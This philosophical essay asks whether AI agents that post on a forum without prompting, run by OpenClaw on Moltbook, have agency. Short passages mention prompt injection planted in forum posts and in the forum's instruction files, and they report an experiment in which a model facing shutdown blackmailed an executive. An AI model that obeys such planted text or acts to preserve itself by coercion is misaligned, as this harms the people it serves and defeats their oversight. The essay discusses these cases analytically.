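# Virtual agency in AI agents that interact without human prompting

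## How an AI agent comes to act without being prompted

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools and memory, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. An ordinary chatbot produces text when a person writes to it and then stops. Some AI agents also start on a timer, post messages that other AI agents read, and continue for weeks without anyone asking for a particular message. The industry calls them agents, but whether they have agency is a separate question. Agency here means the capacity to act that most people would say a dog has and a thermostat lacks. Philosophers have disagreed about what that capacity requires since before language models existed.

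Suppose an owner installs an AI agent on a spare computer and connects it to an online forum where AI agents post. She also writes a persona file for it, a page of plain text describing a character who is curious, blunt and fond of philosophy. While she is at work, the agent wakes every four hours, reads the forum and sometimes posts. On one of these rounds, it replies to another agent's post about whether a being without memories could have a self. The owner did not ask for the reply, did not know the post existed and may never read either.

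The owner is fictional, but many people ran a similar set-up in early 2026 using OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, and Moltbook, a forum that opened to such agents that January. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an owner joined. She sent her agent one message with a link to an instruction file on Moltbook's site. The agent downloaded the file, registered an account and sent back a link, and she confirmed on Twitter that the agent was hers. Following the same file, the agent also added an entry to its own checklist of recurring tasks. If four or more hours had passed since its last visit, it was to fetch a second file from Moltbook and follow it, so she no longer had to prompt it.

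### One cycle of the loop

The cycle starts with a scheduled wake-up, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat. According to *Heartbeat*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, a timer triggers it every thirty minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of log-in), and the owner can change the interval or limit it to certain hours of the day. This timer is separate from the forum's four-hour interval, so an agent on the thirty-minute default wakes eight times in four hours but has reason to visit the forum on only one of them. Between runs, a small scheduling program keeps time and the model does nothing for this agent. If the checklist file exists but is empty, OpenClaw skips the run without calling the model.

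When the timer fires, the software sends the model a stored piece of text. The default text is an instruction to read the checklist, follow it strictly, leave old tasks alone and reply with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention. OpenClaw sends this text "verbatim" as the user message, in the slot where a person's typed message would otherwise go. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that the Hermes agent also sends its timed prompt as an ordinary user message whenever the session is idle and the interval has run out.

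The stored text is a small part of what the model receives. For every run, OpenClaw also writes a new system prompt, the text that comes before any conversation and sets the rules for it. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists the contents: a guide to the available tools, an instruction to continue until the work is done or blocked, a short reminder not to seek power or bypass oversight, and an explanation of the heartbeat. Below these, the software usually pastes in files from the agent's own folder, including the persona file (SOUL.md), the operating rules (AGENTS.md), the checklist (HEARTBEAT.md) and a file of long-term memories (MEMORY.md), up to 20,000 characters each. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by a Northeastern University group that runs several of these agents, points out that the agent does not choose to read its persona file, because the text is already in the prompt when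 the model starts.

Memory works through the same files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the software has saved to disk, and "there is no hidden state." The long-term file holds facts, preferences and decisions. Dated daily notes hold the rest, and the agent can search them when needed. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory across sessions. That is too strong as a description of the software, but it may be close to what users experience. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study that ran OpenClaw agents, found memory from one session to the next "fairly unreliable."

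The model takes all this text as input and produces more text, which may include a tool call, a structured request such as "fetch this address" or "send this comment to that thread". The software detects the request, carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. In the forum example, the first call fetches Moltbook's instructions, the second fetches recent posts, and the third submits the answer about memory and selves. The model only produces text, so its answer reaches the forum only because a conventional program posts it.

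The last step is storage. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the full sequence as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming (passing the output along as the model generates it) and persistence (saving the record of the run). The agent may also write a note to its memory files, and it updates the time of its last forum visit. By default, the next wake-up continues the same session, so the agent's input at four o'clock includes what it did at noon, at least until the software has to condense older material to make room.

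An unprompted act is one that no human message triggered at the time. The model still receives thousands of words on every run, all put there by a person or a program. The interface can obscure this. OpenClaw, for example, hides the timer's prompts from the chat history that the owner sees, although the underlying record may keep them. When the owner scrolls back, she sees no prompt above the agent's message, so it looks more spontaneous than it was.

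A reader of the forum can also easily mistake a prompted post for an unprompted one. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, notes that an owner could tell an agent to post at any time, outside its schedule. The resulting post looks the same as one triggered by a timer. Nobody can tell from a single post whether it was prompted, so Li looked at the timing of many posts by the same account.

### When the other party is also an AI agent

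A cycle like the one above, running on someone else's computer, produced the post in the example. The first agent's software sent the post to Moltbook, which stored it. Some hours later, the second agent started its own cycle and its software fetched the thread. The post then became part of the second model's input, along with a persona file written by the second agent's owner. If the first agent returns to the thread, its software fetches the reply in the same way. The exchange can continue without any person writing anything.

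An agent's user can be another AI. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define a user as an entity, "human or AI", who issues an initial request for an agent's services. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot asks a specialised medical agent for the relevant information. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent asks a clarifying question, it does not become the chatbot's user, because it did not start the exchange.

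Under this definition, most forum posts do not make their authors users of whoever answers. A post about memory and selves is input for the agents that read it, but not a request for a service. A post asking other agents to check a piece of code comes much closer to making its author a user. The difference matters for tracing influence because a chain of requests leads back to somebody who wanted something done, while a chain of remarks may lead back only to several owners who each wanted their agent to be sociable. An AI author does not rule out a human purpose. *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents people who got around Moltbook's checks on who may post and planted text meant to work as instructions on any agent that read it.

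Agents can take part in setting one another up. According to its introduction on Bau Lab's list, an agent named Flux began in a conversation with another agent, Ash, rather than through human set-up. The agents or their collaborators wrote these introductions, so the claim deserves some caution. If it is accurate, people still contributed to Flux's creation, but less directly, by installing Ash, building OpenClaw and training the models.

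### Four layers of human influence

Different people can influence an agent's act at different times, through a direct prompt, a standing instruction, the design of the platform, or training. The last three are forms of indirect instruction, which someone put in place before the act, usually without that act in mind.

A direct prompt is a human message that asks for a particular act now. If the owner sees the post about memory and types "answer that one, and disagree with it", the agent's reply is prompted, even though the model generates every word.

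A standing instruction is text written in advance that the agent reads each time it runs, and the persona file is the clearest example. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends filling this file with tone, opinions, humour and boundaries. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such files. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 timed sessions per agent, and changed one part of the set-up at a time. With the model held constant, an agent whose file described a generous explainer averaged 261 words per post or comment, one with the default file averaged 92, and one whose file described a terse oracle averaged 9. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the persona file is the dominant influence on behaviour. That ranking depends partly on their choice of personas, which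 were as unlike each other as possible. They also ran only one agent per persona, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, though the gap between 9 and 261 words is unlikely to be.

The owner may not have written the file, since OpenClaw comes with a default, the *SOUL.md template*. It opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone," instructs the agent to have opinions, and near the end includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." An agent that announces strong views and a developing sense of self may be following the template closely. Where the software permits it, the agent can also rewrite the file, so its later runs follow instructions that the model partly wrote. *When Agents Talk* acknowledges that owners constrain their agents to different degrees, with some files specifying what to post about and how often and others leaving nearly everything open.

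Platform design covers the choices made by the people who built the agent software and the forum, such as the thirty-minute timer and the instruction file that agents fetch from Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of Moltbook's files with what agents did before and after each change. They give the interval in the forum's checklist entry as thirty minutes, where it had earlier been four hours. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until Moltbook made upvoting an explicit step in the checklist. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist at the start of March 2026, the number of posts per day fell by half, although tens of thousands of owners had changed nothing. In the forum's first days, Willison had already seen the danger that whoever controls its site, legitimately or by breaking in, can give new instructions to every agent that fetches them.

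Through training, the layer furthest from the act, the company that made the model shaped its writing habits and its readiness to follow instructions long before the owner installed anything. Without that readiness, the persona file would have no effect. Training also influences behavior that the other layers leave open. When Wilson and colleagues gave the same files and the same timed prompt to different models, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 216 words per post or comment and posted in five of the forum's communities, while GPT 5.4 averaged 96 words and posted in only one. No owner or forum designer had asked for either pattern. The comparison again rests on a single agent per model.

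All the indirect layers contributed to the agent's answer about memory and selves. The forum's checklist included looking at new posts, the owner's persona file made philosophy a likely subject, and most of what the agent could say about it came from training. None of these layers specified which post the agent would answer or what it would say.

### Three questions about the same agent

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to run without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, with "intention" taken loosely enough to cover software. Acting unprompted therefore does not by itself show that an agent has agency. A program that runs calculations in the background all day, with a calculator as its only tool, has a great deal of autonomy but very little agency. An agent with many powerful tools that stops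 to ask its user for feedback is the reverse case.

People who argue about Moltbook often mean different things by "agency". One question is whether the system appears to be an agent. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh coined the term "virtual agency" in 2009 for the agency that people ascribe to a system because of how they experience it, whatever its inner states.

A system has functional agency if it has the capacities of an agent, such as representing the world, pursuing goals and correcting errors, whether or not it is conscious.

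The most demanding question is whether an AI that acts without being prompted is an agent in the full sense, which means acting on its own reasons and commitments in the way that makes a person answerable for what they do.

Each question requires different evidence about the agent on the forum. To answer the first, researchers would study the people who read its answer. To answer the second, they would test the system, for instance by changing its surroundings and watching whether its behaviour adjusts. For the third, they would have to argue for an account of what makes a reason one's own before they could say which observations would count as evidence.

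## Virtual agency as agency that appears to an observer

Mark Coeckelbergh coined the term "virtual agency" with robots in mind, well over a decade before the first language-model agents. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) asked whether people could reasonably hold a machine responsible when nobody could establish whether it had a mind. He concluded that in principle they could, because people already hold one another responsible without establishing this.

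### The argument from appearance

He starts from what he calls the standard account of agency, as summarised by the philosopher Kenneth Himma. On this account, a movement or output counts as an action only if a mental state, such as a desire or an intention, causes it. A cat is therefore an agent but a plant is not, and a sophisticated computer would be an agent if it had such states and they produced its behaviour. Only moral agents can be responsible for anything, and they must also choose freely and know right from wrong. According to Himma's summary, both of these presuppose consciousness.

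Coeckelbergh sees no way to prove that a machine meets these conditions. If a robot committed mass murder, the standard account would leave it outside morality until someone proved that it had a mind. Philosophers have not agreed on how one person can know that another is conscious either, so a rule that demanded proof would excuse everybody.

People hold one another responsible every day, and in practice they judge by how the other person comes across. A murder trial may depend on whether the accused could control what he did. The court cannot inspect his will, so it reconstructs the scene and his history with the victim. Pet owners do something similar when they treat a dog as if it had plans. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) offers some support from law, arguing that legal intent was never a plain report on inner states and that the law infers it, imputes it and sometimes adopts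 it as a fiction. But in that account the purpose is to allocate blame and manage risk, and a court can impute intent to a company, which does not look like a person. The law may therefore show that responsibility can be assigned without access to minds, but it is weaker evidence that people assign it by appearance instead.

Coeckelbergh concludes from this practice that people are right to ascribe agency and responsibility to non-humans that appear similar to themselves, but only to the extent that these non-humans appear similar. He calls such agency and responsibility "virtual". He also applies the word to humans, so it does not mean fake. He deliberately leaves open whether anything lies behind the appearance.

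The argument is weakest where it moves from what people do to what they may do. Going by appearances works among humans partly because each person knows their own mind and has reason to think that other humans, with similar bodies and upbringings, have similar minds. A language model gives no such reason, since it writes like a person because a company trained it on human writing. Coeckelbergh's defence is partly the practical one that social life would stop if everyone had to settle the facts about minds first. This is convincing for colleagues and family, but less so for a forum for AI agents, where a reader can keep reading without settling the question.

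He also separates virtual agency from virtual moral agency. He thought it likely that some robots would soon appear to act on mental states, but unlikely that any would soon appear to choose freely or use moral imagination. If one did, blame and punishment would also be virtual, and it would be enough for the machine to seem unhappy when scolded. He then asks why anyone should punish it at all. Staged punishment could satisfy an injured person's wish for revenge without hurting anyone, but he doubts that society should cater to that wish and suspects that the practice would make society less humane. On the forum, virtual punishment would amount to a scolding followed by an apology, which language models give readily. Editing the persona file would be a better way for an owner to prevent a repeat.

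### What a reader of the forum sees

Suppose a person opens the thread about memory and selves and reads the agent's reply. In it, the agent picks out a weak point in the other post, disagrees bluntly and seems to care about the answer. The reply looks to her like something an author meant to say, so for her the agent has virtual agency. One philosophical comment hardly makes it look like a moral agent, so virtual responsibility does not yet apply.

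She cannot see whether anyone prompted the reply. On this account, a missing prompt matters only if it changes how the agent appears, which it may well do. If she believes that agents on the site post on their own initiative, the reply looks like the agent's idea, but if she saw the owner's request for it, she would probably see a tool carrying out an order. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose rival theory Coeckelbergh criticises, treat the ability to change state without an outside stimulus as one mark of an agent. For them, what triggered the reply would be a fact about the system that does not depend on the observer.

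The same reply can have a good deal of virtual agency for one observer and hardly any for another. The owner recognises the adjectives from her own persona file, and an engineer with the full record sees the timer's message immediately above the reply. In the newsletter *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares coming upon Moltbook to walking into a room where people one does not understand are already talking. The comparison depends on seeing the agents as people, and someone reading the logs might not have thought of it.

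Coeckelbergh defines virtual agency by what humans ascribe to each other and to some non-humans, but AI agents often interact with no human watching. When one agent's model produces an answer to another agent beginning "you are assuming that", the answer is worded as if the other agent were an author with a view. Whether this counts as ascribing agency on the basis of experience depends on whether the model experiences anything, and the account was supposed to make that kind of question unnecessary. On a strict reading, an exchange has no virtual agency until a human reads it. This is less strange than it sounds, because virtual agency, like conspicuousness, is a relation between a thing and someone looking at it.

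### Whether an ascription can be mistaken

Now suppose the owner secretly wrote the reply and had the agent post it. The reader sees the same text and account name, so she ascribes the same agency. She seems to have made a mistake, but it is hard to say what kind.

Coeckelbergh says that his concept does more than describe how people habitually ascribe agency, and that some perceptions and reconstructions are more adequate than others. Adequacy here cannot mean accuracy about the agent's mental states, but his paper contains two other standards. First, people should ascribe agency in proportion to what appears, so a reader who decides from one blunt comment that the agent despises its owner has gone too far. Second, they should look carefully, as a good court does when it reconstructs a crime. Someone who has read an account's whole history and checked when each post went up, as Li did on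 Moltbook, has a better basis for judgement than someone who has read one reply.

Careful observers would often discover the secretive owner. If the replies came only in her evenings and took up whatever she was arguing about elsewhere, observers would start to see the agent as a mouthpiece and ascribe the agency to her. They could then call their first impression hasty. But if she left no trace, a reader who checked everything and found nothing would have judged as carefully as anyone could. If only appearance decides, the reader cannot have been wrong in any other way. Most people would still say the reader was wrong, because the owner wrote the reply.

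The problem is serious because anyone with access to the message log can check who wrote the reply. Coeckelbergh stays agnostic because nobody can get behind appearances to what another person really thinks or feels, and that reason does not apply to a log. A defender could answer that the log is also an appearance. But then the persona file, the timer and the training data are appearances too, and a careful observer ends up studying how the system works, with little except consciousness out of reach. This is probably the better version of the view, though it gives up much of the contrast between appearance and reality that made the view distinctive. Coeckelbergh might prefer to accept the awkward verdict. In discussing software-run characters in virtual worlds, he says that people may hold a character virtually responsible if its designers create the illusion of a moral agent.

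### Prediction and pretence

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance gives a firmer standard. People who take this stance treat something as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so helps them predict its behaviour, and they take it towards chess programs and even thermostats. The technologist Christopher Horrocks, in *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive* (2026), presents the stance as a predictive strategy that implies nothing about what the system contains. But Dennett himself came to hold that a system is a believer in the full sense if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, because he thought being a believer involves nothing more than that.

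An ascription of beliefs or intentions can fail on either reading. Someone who thinks the agent believes that a self needs memories will expect it to defend that view against the next objection. If it argues the opposite a few hours later, with no sign of having changed its mind, the ascription was poor. Prediction can also expose the secretive owner, since someone who attributes the intentions to her will expect the replies to stop when she goes on holiday. Sometimes a simpler explanation predicts just as well. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, an observer could use the persona file to predict well how much an agent would write, without assuming that the terse agent wanted to be brief.

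Another approach is to treat AI agents as fictional characters, as Fisher does in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* (2025). On this view, "The agent disagrees with the post" is not strictly true, but it is true in the fiction, just as it is true in the comics that Spider-Man saves New York. Developers create the fiction by giving the agent its persona, goals and limits, and in some contexts users help. Fisher acknowledges that AI agents differ greatly from comic-book characters because an agent's statements are often true and its actions have real effects, so he compares the fiction to historical drama.

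Treating virtual agency as pretence explains how an observer can be mistaken about it, which treating it as appearance did not. Children who pretend the floor is lava know it is a floor, but a reader who sincerely believes the forum agent is somebody has mistaken fiction for fact. Fisher therefore wants developers to make the fiction explicit. OpenClaw's default persona file does roughly the opposite by describing the agent as becoming someone, and forum readers see the resulting posts but not the file. Antikythera's *Agentworld*, a brief on societies of AI agents, likewise describes the agents' appearances as largely fictionalised, because models adopt the humanlike guises people find easiest to deal with.

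Fictionalism fits the character better than the software behind it. The owner invented the curious, blunt philosopher in the persona file, but the software that reads the forum, picks a post and submits a reply is real. Calling the character fictional leaves open whether that software is an agent, since a real agent can play a fictional one, as an actor does when playing Hamlet. Fisher expects AI storytellers only in a future where highly sophisticated systems create other agents, but some OpenClaw agents can already rewrite their own persona files, and another agent may have started Flux.

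### Horrocks's virtual intelligence

Horrocks uses "virtual" to deny that these systems have agency. *Virtual Intelligence* (2026) borrows the word from computing, where a virtual machine does the work of a computer without being a separate piece of hardware. Horrocks argues that a language model similarly behaves as if it reasoned and advised, without any agency or judgement. *Why "Virtual Intelligence"?* (2026) defines robust agency as the capacity to initiate and regulate action from commitments that the system itself maintains over time. A language model's parameters persist, but Horrocks does not count them as commitments, because nothing matters to the system. In his view, the intelligence that people meet arises in the exchange, in which a user brings a question and a purpose, the model produces a probable continuation, and the user interprets it as advice.

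Coeckelbergh and Horrocks agree that the impression of agency depends largely on the observer. Coeckelbergh thinks this impression can justify treating the system as an agent, while Horrocks thinks fluent language leads people to misread the system, and that a better name would help correct this. Horrocks's papers differ on inner states. *Why "Virtual Intelligence"?* denies that the system has any standpoint from which things matter, whereas *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive* calls that question unresolved and bases its argument on the system's inability to bear consequences.

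*Virtual Intelligence* describes generative systems as responding exclusively to external prompts, a description that fits a chatbot best. Agents on the forum still literally respond to external prompts, but no person has to be taking part at the time. If an exchange requires a user who brings a purpose and interprets the result, either the thread contains no intelligence until a human reads it, or the second agent can take the user's place.

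Neither option suits Horrocks. Suppose one agent asks for help with a faulty program, another posts a correction, and the first installs it. The program now runs, though no human reads the thread. Any competence the repair required did not come from a human reader's interpretation. If the second agent interpreted the request, a machine did the interpreting that Horrocks assigned to the user.

Horrocks suggests a solution in a later essay, *Virtual Intelligence and the Accountability Chain* (2026). He counts the companies that design an exchange as its most consequential participants, although they never appear in the conversation. He reasons similarly about a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers put a model in charge of a company's email. The model found that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it blackmailed him in as many as 96 runs out of 100. Nobody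 had asked for blackmail, but Horrocks argues that the researchers had set up a familiar plot, which the model completed from a century of science fiction in its training data. By that reasoning, the thread about the faulty program has many human participants, including both owners, the designers of the forum and the companies that trained the models.

This still gives people a role, but it makes the idea of an exchange very broad. If everyone who ever shaped a system takes part in what it does, every machine is always in an exchange with humans, and the phrase no longer helps to locate the intelligence. His claim about commitments does not have this problem, because two agents could repair programs for each other all year without being committed to anything. *A framework for Virtual Intelligence*, the interactive map that accompanies the essays, accordingly sets no upper limit on how capable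 a system without agency might become.

The map also describes what would count as evidence of genuine commitments. A system would be a candidate for having them if it expressed dissatisfaction and acted on it consistently, without prompting, in every channel it could reach and to its own detriment. Under this dissatisfaction criterion, the absence of a prompt is evidence about the system, whereas for Coeckelbergh it mattered only through its effect on an observer. An agent that complains on Moltbook about losing its memories meets part of the criterion. It would also have to raise the matter in its owner's chat and in its email, act on it, for example by saving notes that its rules forbid, and persist when this interfered with its other work.

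*A framework for Virtual Intelligence* presents this threshold as the hardest to fake. But an owner could come close to faking it with one line in the persona file telling the agent to resent its limits and put them ahead of its tasks. The agent might then make the same complaint in every channel, hour after hour, without being asked. A fairer test would be to delete the line and any notes that repeated it, then see whether the dissatisfaction lasted.

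The requirement of a cost is also a problem. If AI systems cannot bear consequences, as Horrocks maintains, nothing is a cost to them and none could ever pass. He could instead count losses that an observer can measure, such as failed tasks or withdrawn access. But he would then also be judging by performance, though over a longer period and in more places than a reader of one thread can see.

### Who answers for the reply

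Horrocks has a practical reason for denying that these systems have agency. He argues that talk of what a system concluded draws attention away from the people who chose to act on its output. He imagines a university hiring committee that asks a language model to compare candidates. Someone remarks that the AI ranked one of them highest, and nobody asks how the prompt framed the criteria or what biases the training data contained. In *Virtual Intelligence and the Accountability Chain* he adds a real case, in which police in Fargo, North Dakota, relied on a facial recognition match to identify Angela Lipps as a fraud suspect. She spent nearly six months in jail, although bank records later placed her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes. An article on AIhub similarly objects to blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" when people set its permissions and decided to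 deploy it.

Agents that run on timers make the excuse easier, because an owner can truthfully say she was asleep when her agent insulted someone.

Coeckelbergh could reply that she is still the person to blame. On his account, an agent that appears to act is responsible only if it also appears to be a moral agent, and in 2009 he thought that no machine did. Until one does, he blames users and designers unless they can show that they are not responsible. If one did, he would still ask how far it seemed to share responsibility with others. Horrocks should agree with some of this, because he concedes that real machine agency would add to human accountability without removing any of it. If so, people can hold the owners of AI systems to account without denying that the systems have agency, though the denial may still discourage careless talk.

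The reply depends on the people being visible. Coeckelbergh presumes that users and designers are responsible because humans, at first sight, appear to be responsible agents. But users and designers do not appear on the forum. The persona file is on the owner's computer, and the thread does not show the companies that trained the models. Machines also look more like moral agents than they did in 2009, since a language model can discuss right and wrong fluently and describe its output as a choice. A company could build an agent that accepts blame and promises to do better while the people who configured it stay out of sight. To prevent that, Coeckelbergh would have to require observers to examine the files behind the thread and the people who wrote them before deciding whom to blame.

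## What a system must have to be an agent in its own right

An engineer who has read the persona file, the message log and the source code knows how the forum agent came to post its reply. She may still not know whether to call it an agent, because that depends on how agency is defined. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed conditions for agency that don't depend on how a system looks to a reader. Quite simple software meets some of these conditions, while bacteria meet others that no existing computer does.

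### Software that runs without supervision

In the 1990s, AI researchers proposed software assistants for the many early web users who were overwhelmed by information, and the word "agent" spread to all sorts of programs. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings responded in 1995 with a definition that computer scientists still cite. In what they called the weak sense, an agent has autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Autonomy, in their definition as quoted in *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025), means operating "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and having some control over one's actions and internal state. Social ability means exchanging messages with other agents or with people. Reactivity means responding in good time to changes in the environment, and pro-activeness means also taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal.

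The forum agent clearly has social ability. It is reactive enough for a forum, although it can take up to four hours to see a new post. Nobody intervened when it wrote the reply about memory and selves, and it controls part of its internal state, since it can save notes for its later runs to read. Pro-activeness is harder to judge. The agent shows no initiative by visiting the forum, because a timer starts each run and the checklist sends it there, but it shows some by picking a thread that nobody had mentioned. It would show more if it opened a new thread because it found an unanswered question in its notes.

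An ordinary script could come close to meeting the same conditions if it posted the weather on the forum every morning, answered questions about rain and warned of coming storms. It would run unsupervised, exchange messages, respond to changes and sometimes post first. Whether it takes the initiative depends on whether warning people is the program's goal or only the programmer's, and the weak sense of "agent" doesn't settle that. Wooldridge and Jennings kept a strong sense for systems with human-like mental states. In 1997, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser suggested another way to separate agents from mere programs. Their agent pursues its own agenda over time and acts to affect what it will sense later. The forum agent's reply may draw an answer that it reads on its next visit, but the script's forecasts don't affect the weather.

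### Capacities that come in degrees

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) attributes functional agency to a system that generates actions, has a model of their outcomes and can adapt. A thermostat does not qualify because it cannot adapt. If someone leaves a window open in January, the thermostat runs the heating all day and does the same the next time.

The forum agent adapts to context without changing its parameters, the numbers set during training. If its posts in one community got no answers, a note about this could lead it to try another community the next day. According to the paper, language models have a weaker outcome model than self-driving cars because they work from correlations between prompts and responses, while a car's software models how its actions change its situation. Running a language model in a loop helps because the agent receives the result of each tool call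 before making the next, but it can receive a result without having predicted it.

In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton propose a fuller list of seven capacities. They give each system a profile across these capacities rather than seek a single definition of an agent, so a system can be high on one and low on another. The July 2026 update of the paper names OpenClaw among agents that work entirely in digital environments.

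Representation is the capacity to detect and represent the environment, one's own state and the available behaviours. The forum agent receives all of these as text: the thread, its notes and its list of tools. Goal-directedness is having goals and spending internal resources on them, and the agent spends its runs taking part in the forum. Expectation is assigning a value to each available behaviour based on those goals. A language model may generate reasons for answering one thread rather than another, but it is an open question whether anything inside it corresponds to an expected value. Decision-making is selecting and starting a behaviour. This is easier to observe, because the agent answered one post and left the others alone.

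The agent also has some capacity for planning and self-monitoring, since it carries out a sequence of calls and can respond when one fails. Learning means detecting that an outcome differed from what one expected and revising the expectation. The agent can do this only by saving a note and reading it later, so its learning is limited to what its notes contain. Autonomy, the last capacity, means exercising the other six without outside control. The agent has a great deal of it while its owner is at work.

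Starting on a timer adds little to a system's agency, as Chai and Railton's example of a robot vacuum cleaner shows. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room by moving around it, starts up periodically to check for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. Like the forum agent, it starts without a message from anybody. Chai and Railton still give it a low agency profile, alongside the larva of a sponge, which can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place on a reef to settle, but cannot plan. Both are agents of a limited sort because they use outside information and internal resources to get something done. A grain of sand that the current happened to carry along the larva's path would not be an agent. The forum agent is well above the vacuum cleaner in representation and planning, but about equal to it in its ability to start itself.

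A high profile does not imply that an AI agent has an inner life. Chai and Railton think that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and feeling, and that a supportive chatbot only simulates being supportive. They also say that humans still set most end goals for AI agents, which can choose only sub-goals and plans.

### Acts with reasons behind them

A profile measures what a system can do, but it leaves out what makes one of its outputs an action. Coeckelbergh started from the standard theory of action, a causal account chiefly associated with Donald Davidson. It holds that the agent's own intention, or the belief and desire behind it, must cause the act. Suppose the owner posts on the forum herself because she wants to defend a friend and believes that a reply will help. That belief and desire are her reason for typing and also cause her to type. If her cat walks across the keyboard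 and posts something, she has not acted, because her belief and desire did not cause the post.

Davidson illustrated a difficulty with this using a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that letting go would achieve it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. His belief and desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. For the act to be intentional, the mental states have to cause the movement in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what that way is.

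Before it replies, an AI agent may generate a plan, such as to object to an argument because it is circular. Functionalists identify a mental state by what it does in a system, so they could count one state of the model as a belief that the argument is circular and another as a desire to object. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reject this approach but admit that it makes agency in such systems hard to rule out. In their example, a person reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella, and a language model can draw the same inference from the forecast.

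The written plan also has to produce the reply in the right way. If the agent would have given the same reply after a plan to agree, the plan did not produce it. An experimenter could test this by editing the plan and running the model again. Asking the agent afterwards why it objected is less useful. Models readily give such explanations, but Timaite and Castelle point to research that casts doubt on the relationship between these explanations and the outputs they are supposed to explain.

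In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models have no reasons of their own to act on. A shopping list is about milk only because a shopper uses it that way, whereas the shopper's thought is about milk without anyone having to interpret it. Philosophers call the list's meaning derived and the thought's meaning intrinsic. Keshet holds that the apparent meaning of a model's states and outputs is all derived, that the model does not own its outputs as commitments, and that reasons do not guide them.

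His title refers to the way models produce text. A model gives each possible next word or word fragment a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. If the owner reran the session, the agent might agree with the post it had attacked. An agent whose opinion depended on the draw would hardly have chosen that opinion. But if it attacked the post in ninety-nine reruns out of a hundred, the model and its input would explain the attack, and the draw would explain only the wording. Keshet would then have to base his argument on the missing commitments, as Horrocks does.

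Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. As Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* reports, he argued in 2025 that some language model agents have functional free will. An entity has it if people cannot understand and predict its behaviour without assuming that it has goals, faces real alternatives and acts on its intentions. His examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an assassin drone he made up.

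The forum agent probably meets these conditions. It answered one post out of the many it could have answered, and an observer can predict its next replies better by assuming it has intentions than by following billions of calculations. Keshet rejects this kind of argument, which relies on Dennett's intentional stance, because he thinks an explanation in terms of intentions can be useful without showing that the intentions are real.

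His point about sampling weakens Martela's argument less, because Martela also draws on the philosopher Christian List. List holds that alternatives exist at the level of psychology, where several options can be open to someone even if physics permits only one outcome. On this view, an agent with the randomness switched off could still have had alternatives, even though it would give the same reply every time.

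Martela claims less than the phrase "free will" suggests. He does not say that these agents are conscious or that their intentions alter physical chains of cause and effect. He also calls free will necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, so his view that responsibility may move from developers to the AI agent is puzzling. It is especially puzzling because he says in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct an AI how to behave.

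### What is up to the agent

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) say in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that accounts of agency requiring beliefs and desires exclude most animals. They are also dissatisfied with treating agency as a matter of degree, because people treat an agent differently from a machine with some agent-like qualities. People rely on machines without trusting them, and keep fail-safes in place. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil therefore want a threshold for agency that does not require a system to be alive or conscious.

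This account of agency begins with the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that an agent is something that things can be up to. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the sofa, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent at a given moment depends on its environment, its accessible history (what it has learned and done as an individual) and its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its surroundings, which it can extend). Its actions then change all three. An agent must also form new goals while pursuing its original ones. A capuchin monkey that learns to get food by cracking things open with a stone may then try the stone on every object it finds.

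Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call the resulting behaviour authentic because it comes from the particular individual's own past. Someone who knows the type of agent can predict the range of things it might do, but would need its whole history to predict exactly what it will do.

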